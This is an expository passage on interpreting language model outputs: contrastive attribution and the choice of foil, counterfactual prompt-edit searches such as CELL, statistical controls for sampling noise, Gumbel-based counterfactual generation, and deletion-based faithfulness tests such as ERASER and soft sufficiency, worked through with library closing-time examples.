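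Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. That may be too strong, because someone asked why a person is a surgeon may think of other medical jobs without being told to. The result is better evidence against assuming that a foil will make an explanation more plausible. The difference between plain and contrastive explanations can also matter when the two are highly correlated. In one biography of a nurse, the plain explanation ranked "worked" highest and the contrastive one ranked "abortion" highest, so a reader who saw only the top few words would get a different account from each.

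### Choosing the foil

The same response can have a different contrastive explanation for each foil. The table adds two more foils to the "barking" example, again using invented numbers.

| Deleted word | Plain score | Rather than "crying" | Rather than "walking" | Rather than "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "dog" | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "from" | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 |

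All these scores are correct. "From" explains why the model wrote "barking" rather than "bark", but almost nothing about the other two choices. Contrastive attribution therefore does not correct an error in the plain scores when it removes "from".

Yin and Neubig found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They computed explanations for frequent words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils that had similar explanations. For the target "black", one group contained colours and another mostly nationalities and places. When the foils were other colours, a word such as "relativity" helped explain "black", presumably because black holes often come up in texts about relativity.

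The easiest foil to choose automatically is the model's second most probable token, but it may not be interesting. If the model's first choice is "six" and its second is "6", the contrast only explains why the model wrote the time as a word instead of a digit, not why it chose that time. Someone who wanted to make a model look good could also pick whichever foil gave the most respectable explanation, so anyone who publishes an explanation should name the foil.

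A better foil is the answer the questioner expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the person's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in it. A visitor who believes the library closes at eight every day needs to know what made the model write "six" rather than "eight". The system has to ask what the visitor expected or guess, and a wrong guess produces an explanation that is correct but doesn't answer the visitor's question.

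The question of why a model wrote "six" rather than "eight" may rest on a false premise. With sampling, a model may write "six" even though "eight" was more probable. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a probabilistic hypothesis cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the second at least as probable as the first. Contrastive scores would still show which words raised the score of "six" relative to "eight", but not why "six" appeared. The logit difference between "six" and "eight" may also be just as large without any of the notices, which can be checked by running the model on a prompt that omits them.

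Most of the experiments above compare single tokens, whereas people usually want to compare whole responses. One way to do so is to subtract the log probability of a complete foil $y'$ from that of the response $y$:

$$D(x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y' \mid x)$$

A unit's score is then how far $D$ falls when the unit is deleted. For example, the response might be "The library closes at six, so come early" and the foil "The library closes at eight, so there is no hurry". The words before "six" and "eight" contribute nothing to $D$ because they are the same in both texts. At "six" and "eight", the normaliser cancels as before. After that, the model is continuing from different words in each text, so the normalisers differ and do not cancel. The scores then mix the reasons for the closing time with the reasons for the advice that follows.

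The user also has to write the foil, and there are far more possible sentences than possible words. CELL, covered in the next section, instead edits the prompt until the model gives a different response, so the user does not have to supply a foil.

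## What can be learned from a small change to the prompt that changes the answer?

Unlike contrastive attribution, a contrastive prompt does not need a foil. A program edits the prompt slightly until the response changes in a chosen way, and the edit is the explanation. If changing "six" to "nine" in the library's Friday notice changes the response from "At six" to "At nine", the user has good reason to think the model was using the notice.

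A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower. Two tools from 2021, MiCE and Polyjuice, applied the idea to text. MiCE edits a text until a classifier assigns it to a different class, and Polyjuice writes varied rewordings of a sentence for researchers to try on a model. With a classifier, the search can stop when the label changes, but generated text has no label, so someone has to decide what counts as a different response.

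### How CELL searches for an edit

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, leave that decision to the user. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ the model's response, and let $x'$ be an edited prompt with response $y'$. CELL looks for the edited prompt that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(y, y') \ge \delta$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the edit, $g$ is a score for how the new response differs from the old one, and $\delta$ is a threshold. CELL searches for the smallest edit whose response scores at least $\delta$.

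The explanation depends heavily on how the change in the response is scored. A preference score is high when the new response is less preferable than the original, so it suits someone who wants to know what made the original good. A contradiction score uses an entailment model to detect whether the new response contradicts the original. A third score uses BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Changing "At six" to "The library closes at 6 p.m." or to "At eight" would alter the BLEU score considerably, but only "At eight" would contradict the original.

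CELL edits a prompt by masking a unit of it and having the language model T5 fill the gap, so the result usually reads like an ordinary prompt. There are too many combinations of units to try them all, as with exact Shapley values.

m-CELL, the simpler of the paper's two searches, is greedy (the "m" stands for "myopic"). It tries an edit to each unit, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there if the score is still below the threshold. With 20 units, three rounds would take 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 queries, and the number grows quickly for longer prompts. The main method, CELL, has a fixed limit on queries and chooses which edits to test within that limit. Both methods need only the model's text, so they work with commercial services. CELL is the contrastive method in the ICX360 toolkit.

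Suppose a search finds that changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" in a prompt changes the model's response. This edit is much easier to read than a list of scores, and a user who sees it will probably conclude that the model wrote the original response because of the word "right-wing". Finding an edit that changes the response does not by itself justify that conclusion.

### Measuring the search's success

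Luss and colleagues report that their methods were effective for open-ended text generation, automated red teaming (the search for prompts that make a model misbehave) and explaining why conversations deteriorate. One natural measure of success is how often an edited prompt leads to a response that contradicts the original response.

This measure says less about the quality of the edits than it seems to, because a search tries many of them. Suppose a method that makes a single attempt succeeds on 13% of prompts. If it could try ten times, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once on

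$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%$$

of the prompts. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts are much harder to change than others, so the true figure would be lower. But a fair comparison between a search and a simpler method would give both the same number of queries.

If the entailment model that guides the search also decides which responses count as contradictions, the search has an advantage beyond its extra attempts. Every entailment model makes mistakes, and a search for high scores will find some pairs of responses that the model wrongly labels as contradictions, which it would then count as successes. A different entailment model, or people reading the pairs, would be a better judge.

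### Does the edited wording explain the response?

Even if the contradiction is genuine and the edit produced it, the user can't conclude that the edited words were *the* reason for the response, because other edits might have had the same effect.

Goethals and colleagues show how common it is for a small change to the prompt to change the answer. Their method masks words with underscores, has the model write several responses to each masked prompt, and uses a classifier to score them. A set of words counts as an explanation if masking all of it moves the score past a threshold and masking only part of it does not. The method tries single words first, then larger sets, and stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

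In one case study, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", both models wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. The table shows what happened when Goethals and colleagues masked each explanation the method found.

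| Model | Masked words | Right-leaning stories out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | None | 8 |
| OLMo | "Trump" | 0 |
| OLMo | "Democrat" | 0 |
| OLMo | "accusation" | 0 |
| OLMo | "challenges" | 1 |
| OLMo | "to" | 1 |
| Llama | None | 8 |
| Llama | "RFK" | 3 |
| Llama | "accusation" and "after" | 3 |

For OLMo, masking "to" works nearly as well as masking "Trump", although "to" has no political leaning, so the first result alone doesn't show that the word "Trump" was responsible. Perhaps the right-leaning stories depended on the whole headline, so that almost any damage to it made them less likely. The underscores may also have produced odd stories that the classifier, which has to pick one of three labels, happened not to label right-leaning. OLMo had 4.8 explanations per headline on average, close to the limit of five, so there were probably more to find.

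A single contrastive prompt therefore shows that one change is enough to alter the response, but not that it is the only such change or an especially important one. In this respect it is less informative than a set of scores, which at least covers the whole prompt. Asking for several different edits helps, because a user who sees all five explanations for OLMo is unlikely to rely heavily on any one of them.

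Infilling causes a different problem, since T5 can change what the prompt means. Suppose it changes "When does the library close on Friday?" to "When does the library open on Friday?" and the model now responds "At nine". An entailment model given only the two responses may well classify them as contradictory. But both are correct, so the edit shows only that the model's response depends on the question, which the user presumably knew. The conservatism example may be similar. "Conservatism" is a broader topic than "right-wing conservatism", so a good response to one should differ from a good response to the other. We can't tell from the edit alone whether the difference was due to the word "right-wing" or to the narrower topic.

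Separating the effect of wording from that of meaning requires edits that change one and keep the other. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in OLMo's explanations, relative to how common they were, and looked for them in about 21,000 headlines they had not analysed before. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time from the 100 headlines with the most of these words, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. This comparison doesn't separate words from topics, because headlines that mention Netanyahu tend to be about the same few subjects. Goethals and colleagues then replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The share of right-leaning stories fell to 31.4%, although the headlines meant more or less the same.

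This is fairly strong evidence that particular wording mattered, at least for a model with a billion parameters. It would be stronger if Goethals and colleagues had also replaced 20 other words in the same headlines. They made a similar comparison in a case study of stories, where they paraphrased whole sentences and measured negative sentiment. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified lowered the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. So nearly three quarters of the improvement could be had by rewording sentences chosen at random.

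In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) add, remove or replace one concept at a time across many prompts, then summarise in plain language which kinds of edit predictably change a model's behaviour. For example, they found that adding irrelevant variables to mathematical problems confused GPT-5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 models or o4-mini. A pattern like this is less likely to be a coincidence than one successful edit, but it describes a model's tendencies and may not explain the response that a user is asking about.

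The model being explained can also write the edits itself, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The edits are then a form of self-explanation.

### When sampling changes the response

With sampling, the response can change even if the edit had no effect. Suppose that running the same prompt again produces a contradiction 2% of the time. If a search tries 50 edits and none of them affects the model at all, the probability of at least one contradiction is

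$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

The search will stop at that contradiction and present the edit as an explanation. The user sees a small change to the prompt and a contradictory response, just as they would if the edit had a real effect. This is more likely in a longer search, whereas a method that makes a single attempt would have only a 2% chance of it.

A resampling control would run the unedited prompt as many times as the search runs edited ones, and count how often the responses contradict the original response. Without this control, we can't tell how many of a search's successes came from random sampling rather than from the edits. Sampling alone can produce a high success rate only if the search is long or the model often contradicts itself. But even after a short search, any individual contrastive prompt could have succeeded by chance.

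Greedy decoding avoids the problem in principle, but it doesn't make every contrast meaningful. If "six" has a probability of 0.50 and "eight" 0.49, almost any edit could reverse their order. The explanation would then present a trivial edit as the reason for the new answer, even though the two answers were nearly tied before the edit.

Goethals and colleagues account for the randomness of sampling by scoring many responses to each prompt. In their introductory example, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most had negative sentiment but some were positive, so comparing a single pair of stories could not show the effect of "horrible". Without that word, the average sentiment rose above zero, although many stories were still negative.

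The number of responses needed depends on how close the score is to the threshold. In a study of toxic text, OLMo responded toxically to one prompt in 6 of 100 runs, and an edit counted as an explanation if it brought that number below 5. If the true rate is 6%, an edit that does nothing will still pass this test about 28% of the time. The prompt had 17 words, so we would expect edits to four or five of them to pass by chance. The explanations found for this prompt left 0 or 1 toxic responses in 100, which an edit with no effect would achieve 1.5% of the time. However, Goethals and colleagues had selected prompts with high counts, so the true rate may have been lower than 6%. At 3%, an edit with no effect would leave 0 or 1 toxic responses 19% of the time. The result for the Trump headline is much more reliable, because a fall from 8 in 10 to 0 is very unlikely to happen by chance.

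Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, replace the fixed threshold with a significance test. They sample $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one, and use embeddings to measure how similar the responses are. The first set of similarities compares the original prompt's responses with each other, which shows how much they vary without an edit. The second compares the original prompt's responses with the edited prompt's. If the edit has no effect, the two sets should look alike. A single number, $T$, measures how much they differ.

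To find out whether $T$ is unusually large, the test pools all $2k$ responses, splits them at random into two groups, and calculates $T$ again. It does this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

If 9 of 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the observed one, $p$ is 0.01. The splits reuse the responses already collected, so they need no further queries to the model.

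In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. None of the four medical roles they tried had a detectable effect on GPT-4's responses, but "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a reviewer for a machine-learning conference) did. Gemma 2 9B did not follow this pattern, since three medical roles had a significant effect on it and none of the four other roles did. But Llama 3.1 8B followed it slightly better than GPT-4, so the researchers' conclusion that small models did not follow the pattern isn't true of all of them. With 72 combinations of role and model, we would expect three or four to reach the 5% significance level by chance even if no role had an effect.

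The same problem affects a search like CELL's. If it tested 50 ineffective edits at the 5% level, it would find at least one significant result 92% of the time. The standard correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides the level by the number of edits, so each edit would need a p-value of 0.001 or less. CELL could address the problem with less computation by finishing the search first, then running the original prompt and the chosen edit 20 more times each. If the edited prompt contradicts the original response in 15 of the new runs and the original prompt does so in none, the effect is real. If the edited prompt contradicts it in only one run and the original prompt in none, the difference the search found was probably due to chance.

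### Keeping the sampling noise fixed

Repeated runs show whether an edit to the prompt changes the model's responses in general, but not whether it would have changed this particular response. To find that out, we would have to rerun the model with the edited prompt and the same random draws that were used to sample the original response.

The Gumbel-max method makes this possible by separating the luck from the model. Before choosing a token, the program draws a random number $u_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total:

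$$t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + u_i), \qquad u_i = -\ln(-\ln r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so $u_i$ follows a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the $u_i$, so once they are fixed, the prompt determines the response.

Suppose the library model is choosing between "six" and "eight", and the noise is 0.2 for "six" and 0.5 for "eight". The table uses log probabilities instead of logits, but this doesn't change which token is chosen.

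| Prompt | Probability of "six" | Total for "six" | Total for "eight" | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | "six" |
| Without the umbrella notice | 0.65 | −0.43 + 0.2 = −0.23 | −1.05 + 0.5 = −0.55 | "six" |
| Without the Friday notice | 0.20 | −1.61 + 0.2 = −1.41 | −0.22 + 0.5 = 0.28 | "eight" |

With the same noise, removing the umbrella notice leaves the response unchanged, while removing the Friday notice changes it. Over many draws of the noise, removing the umbrella notice would change the choice 5% of the time. If the program instead drew new noise for each prompt, the choices with and without the umbrella notice would differ 44% of the time, almost entirely because the noise differed.

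This method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original one only if the edit multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original's. If token $t$ won originally, then $\log p_t + u_t \ge \log p_s + u_s$ for any other token $s$. If the edit adds at least as much to $\log p_t$ as to $\log p_s$, $t$ stays ahead. An edit that doesn't change the probabilities therefore can't change the response, so the false contrasts in the calculation with 50 edits would not occur.

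Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build this method into the sampler. Their program saves the state of the random number generator at every step so that it can reproduce the noise later. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra and her search for an island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest with the same noise. The new story began just like the old one, but it ended with Maeve and her lost love reunited, whereas Lyra had ended up alone. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. In a larger test, they had Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B respond to 2,000 questions, then replaced a token in the first half of each response and, in a separate version, a token in the second half. The models rewrote the text after the replaced token, and it stayed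 closer to the original with the same noise than with fresh noise.

The noise is often not saved, so Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer it from the finished text. At each position, the token in the text must have had the highest total of logit plus noise. Their algorithm draws a value for that total, then draws lower totals for the other tokens, and subtracts the logits to get the noise. This gives one set of noise that could have produced the text. Other sets could have produced it too, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactual responses.

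Ravfogel and colleagues studied changes to the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then asked how the original model's sentences would have read after the edit. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the new version, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The edit was meant to change only the city, but it also changed the founder and the date.

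Neither team tested prompt edits, although Chatzi and colleagues' definition covers them. Prompt edits would probably work well at the start of a response and less well later on, because the noise is tied to each position in the text. If an edit makes the model add one word near the beginning, every later word is chosen using noise that originally applied to a different word, so changes after that point may again be due to luck.

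The method also depends on an assumption about how the sampler turns randomness into words, which no experiment on the model's outputs can confirm. Suppose "six" and "eight" each have a probability of ½, with or without an edit to the prompt. One sampler tosses a coin and writes "six" for heads and "eight" for tails, whichever prompt it gets. Another does the same with the original prompt but swaps the two words with the edited one. Both match the model's probabilities, but if the toss is the same for both prompts, the edit changes only the second sampler's answer. Chatzi and colleagues make their assumption true by controlling the sampler. For text from an ordinary sampler, researchers have to choose what to assume. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to the logits and takes the highest total, the noise has to be Gumbel noise. They defend assuming this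 kind of sampler by pointing to its long use in research on human decisions.

Chatzi and colleagues note that stability is no longer guaranteed when the sampler discards unlikely tokens, as many do, though their experiments still produced similar texts in that case. They also cite Haugh and Singal's objection that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that fixing the noise also favours the response the model actually gave. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "six" from 0.70 to 0.35, with "eight" as the only alternative. Fresh runs of the edited prompt give "six" 35% of the time. But if we know that the model originally wrote "six" and keep the noise that led to it, the probability of getting "six" again after the edit is 0.35/0.70, or 50%. The 35% figure is the relevant one for deciding how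 to word future prompts, while the 50% figure applies when asking whether a past response would have been different.

Computing the second number requires the logits, and the researcher must either control the sampler or assume how it works. Users of a service that returns only text have to run both prompts repeatedly instead.

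## How is it tested whether an explanation reflects what the output depended on?

A contrastive prompt is easy to check by running both prompts again. A list of scores is harder to check, because it covers the whole prompt at once and most of its numbers don't correspond to the result of any single run. Researchers therefore have to turn the scores into a prediction that the model's behaviour could contradict.

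### Removing the evidence, or everything else

Most tests delete either the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest or all the other parts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave these two tests the names that researchers still use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right label, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. Let $r$ be the passages that an explanation selects from an input $x$, and let $m$ be the probability of the model's original prediction. Then

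$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the output's probability falls when the selected passages are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those passages are kept. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the probability of "At six" is 0.9 with all the library's notices, 0.3 without the Friday notice and 0.85 with only the Friday notice. The Friday notice then has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Rezaee and colleagues measured what remains of the output instead of how far it falls, so in their figures lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency are better.

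The two measures detect different omissions. If two notices give the closing time and the explanation names only one, that notice is sufficient, but comprehensiveness is close to zero because the other notice still gives the time when the named one is removed. If the answer requires both notices and the explanation names only one, comprehensiveness is high, but that notice alone is not sufficient.

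To test scores instead of selected passages, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The table shows their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. The last column shows how highly the scores rank the words that people marked, and higher values are better.

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
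|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention weights agree best with people, but they have the lowest comprehensiveness of any method except random scores. LIME does best on both deletion tests, though its lead on sufficiency is small.

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible measures, and one of their results is ambiguous. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's selections had a sufficiency of −0.154, meaning that an older type of classifier was more confident when it saw only the selected words than when it saw the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence against the answer, or the classifier may have reacted strangely to a text made of fragments. A deletion test cannot distinguish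 these cases, because interpreting its scores requires assuming that a model treats a shortened text like a complete one with less information.

### When the test repeats the method

The first step of a perturbation curve deletes the unit that a method ranks highest. Leave-one-out ranks units by the effect of deleting each one alone, so if it uses the same units and scalarizer as the curve, no other method can produce a larger effect at that step.

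This guarantee covers only the first step. Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, which is worth 0.9 of the output, and sentence C adds 0.1 by itself. Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 0.1. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

| Sentences deleted | Fall, leave-one-out order (C, A, B) | Fall, Shapley order (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
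| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Leave-one-out scores better than the Shapley order if the test stops after one sentence, but worse over the whole curve, where the Shapley order has an area of 0.47 against 0.23. Stopping early therefore favours methods that delete one unit at a time. The MExGen tests also stopped early, yet leave-one-out usually came slightly behind C-LIME and L-SHAP, so this advantage did not decide those results.

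Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, make a similar point about Value Zeroing, a method that blanks out each token's internal representation and measures the effect. They call it a theoretical upper bound for deletion tests based on probability changes. This claim is too strong after the first deletion, for the reason just given. When they counted label changes instead, attention weights did better than Value Zeroing on Mistral 7B.

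In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for the words that gave the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness scores. Their best search beat the next-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Searching this way is legitimate if the user wants to know which words' removal would change the output most, since the search looks for those words. But the high score is then not independent evidence that the explanation describes the model well in any other respect.

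An explanation gets a weaker advantage of the same kind when it is evaluated with the same scalarizer used to produce it. Suppose deleting the umbrella notice changes the output from "At six" to "It closes at six", and the embedding model used as a scalarizer rates these as quite different. The explanation will give the umbrella notice a high score, and a perturbation curve computed with the same scalarizer will support that score, although the answer has not changed. An entailment scalarizer would reveal the mistake. The MExGen comparisons with mismatched scalarizers are therefore more convincing.

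### Prompts that nobody would write

Deleting words can leave damaged text such as "On the library at". If the response changes, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may handle damaged text poorly. The damage may be why masking the word "to" in a headline changed OLMo's news stories so much.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) raised this objection for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images and trains a new classifier on what is left. Because the new classifier is trained on altered images, they are familiar to it, and a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. On this test, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

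Retraining can also mislead, because the new model may use information that the original ignored. Suppose the library always gives its hours in two places and the original model reads only the first. A model trained on prompts without the first statement will learn to use the second. Its accuracy won't fall, so the first statement will wrongly appear not to have mattered to the original model. Retraining a large language model for every explanation would also take far too much computation. DeYoung and colleagues described their measures as similar in concept to ROAR, but they did not retrain the model.

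Hase and colleagues argued that a model's response to unfamiliar text partly reflects accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. Two models could behave identically on ordinary prompts but differently on incomplete ones. Their explanations would then differ for a reason unrelated to how the models handle ordinary prompts. Hase and colleagues proposed training the model once on a mixture of complete and incomplete texts, so that deletion tests can be applied fairly to the same model people use.

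### Training a model to read text with gaps

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models.

They define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict what happens when someone edits the input:

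$$\lvert \Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell \rvert \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the logit, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change predicted from the scores alone, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. If the scores predict that masking the Friday notice will lower the logit of "six" by 3, but it falls by 2.6, the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.5 and fails at 0.3. The second condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the edited inputs.

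This definition always refers to a particular model, set of edits and tolerance, so it allows for degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended. It also distinguishes a deletion test that failed because the scores were wrong from one that failed because it used inputs the model had never learned to handle.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to restore tokens that the training program has replaced with a mask token, rather than to predict the next token. The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to nearly all, so the mask comes to represent missing information at that position. When the team later trained the model to follow instructions, they masked tokens in users' messages as well as in responses, to keep masked prompts familiar to the model.

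To score a prompt token, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients. They start from the embedding of the mask, $e_{\text{mask}}$, move in $S$ small steps to the embedding of the real token, $e_i$, and add up the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(e_i - e_{\text{mask}})\cdot\nabla_{e^{(s)}}\,\ell_y, \qquad e^{(s)} = e_{\text{mask}} + \frac{s}{S}\,(e_i - e_{\text{mask}})$$

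This doesn't quite match their definition of a token's influence, which is the fall in the logit when the mask replaces that token. The sum approximates that fall if only one token moves along the path. In the usual form of integrated gradients, all the tokens move together, so a token's score can differ from the effect of masking it alone. Only the ends of the path are states the model was trained on, although the researchers describe the whole path that way, because training uses real tokens and masks, not blends of the two. Masking one token at a time would avoid both problems but would need one run per token.

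The paper offers less evidence on input attribution than its title suggests. Its four interpretability measures concern a module in Steerling-8B that routes the model's predictions through about 33,000 named concepts and a larger number of unnamed ones. For example, the share of each prediction that passes through the module rose from 85% after the first stage of training to 89% after the last. Training on masks makes a fair deletion test possible, but none of the four measures tests whether the token scores predict the effect of masking.

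#### What the training cost

Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, none newer than 2025, ranged from 48.2% (Llama 2 7B) to 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B), with a mean of 57.8%. Each had used between two and 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider after the model was trained on instructions, when it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five similar models averaged 45.4%.

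One of those models, LLaDA 8B, also learned by restoring masked tokens, and it averaged 61.8% and 54.7% in the two comparisons. It used more computation too, but its results suggest that training on masks does not in itself seriously hurt performance. Madsen and colleagues measured the concept module's effect on performance more carefully. They trained models with and without it across three orders of magnitude of computation and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. But both models in each pair had the same training objective, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

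Too much masking clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. As the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80% during pretraining, the score peaked when about half the tokens were masked and then lost roughly a quarter of its value. The researchers later continued training from the same checkpoint in two ways. The MMLU score was 28.0% with heavy masking and 41.6% with masking spread evenly over all levels. They used the even schedule from then on.

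Masking also measures something slightly different from deletion, because a model trained to restore masked words will try to infer them from the rest of the prompt. If someone masks "six" in the Friday notice and another notice gives the time of the last loans on Fridays as a quarter to six, the model may infer the closing time. The test then measures how much worse the model does when it has to infer the word, which can be useful to know but doesn't show what would have happened if the library had never put up the notice.

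None of this helps explain an existing commercial model. Adding masked inputs during fine-tuning, as Madsen had done in earlier work, takes less compute but requires access to the model's weights. The explanation then describes the fine-tuned model, which may behave differently from the original.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan (2024) tried to make deletion less drastic by randomizing it. In their sufficiency test, each token's embedding is kept with a probability equal to the token's score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and is otherwise replaced with zeros. A token with a score of 0.7 is therefore kept in about 70% of runs, compared with about 30% in their comprehensiveness test.

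Both tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance in the sufficiency test and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance in the comprehensiveness test. Then

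$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Higher results are better on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do better on these tests by giving words higher scores, even if those scores are no more accurate. A method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test, which helps preserve the output, and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, which helps change it. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb film reviews.

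| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores come second of the eight methods they compared, apparently because they keep the most text.

The correction raises every score to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target $\pi$:

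$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The order is the same, but the first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07. With a target of 0.5, the first method's scores stay as they are ($\alpha = 1$). The second method's scores become their square roots ($\alpha = \tfrac12$), which are identical to the first method's. The uncorrected test would have treated them as different explanations. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

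After the correction, random scores fell to last place in the sufficiency test on the same film reviews for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Value Zeroing rose from last place to first for one model and second for the other.

#### The method introduced with the correction

The paper also introduces an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, for models that generate text one token at a time. For each layer, it estimates how much the information that attention takes from token $i$ raised the logit $\ell_t$ of the next token:

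$$H_i = \max\left(0,\; \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right)$$

Here $H_i$ is a score, not a distance. $v_{ic}$ is number $c$ in the list that token $i$ supplies, $\lambda_i$ is a rescaled measure of how well the token matches the layer's query, and the gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to $o_c$, the corresponding number in the layer's output. Grad-ELLM adds these scores over several layers. It takes about 0.3 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing. It needs access to the model's internals, and it can't show evidence against a response because the formula takes the maximum with zero.

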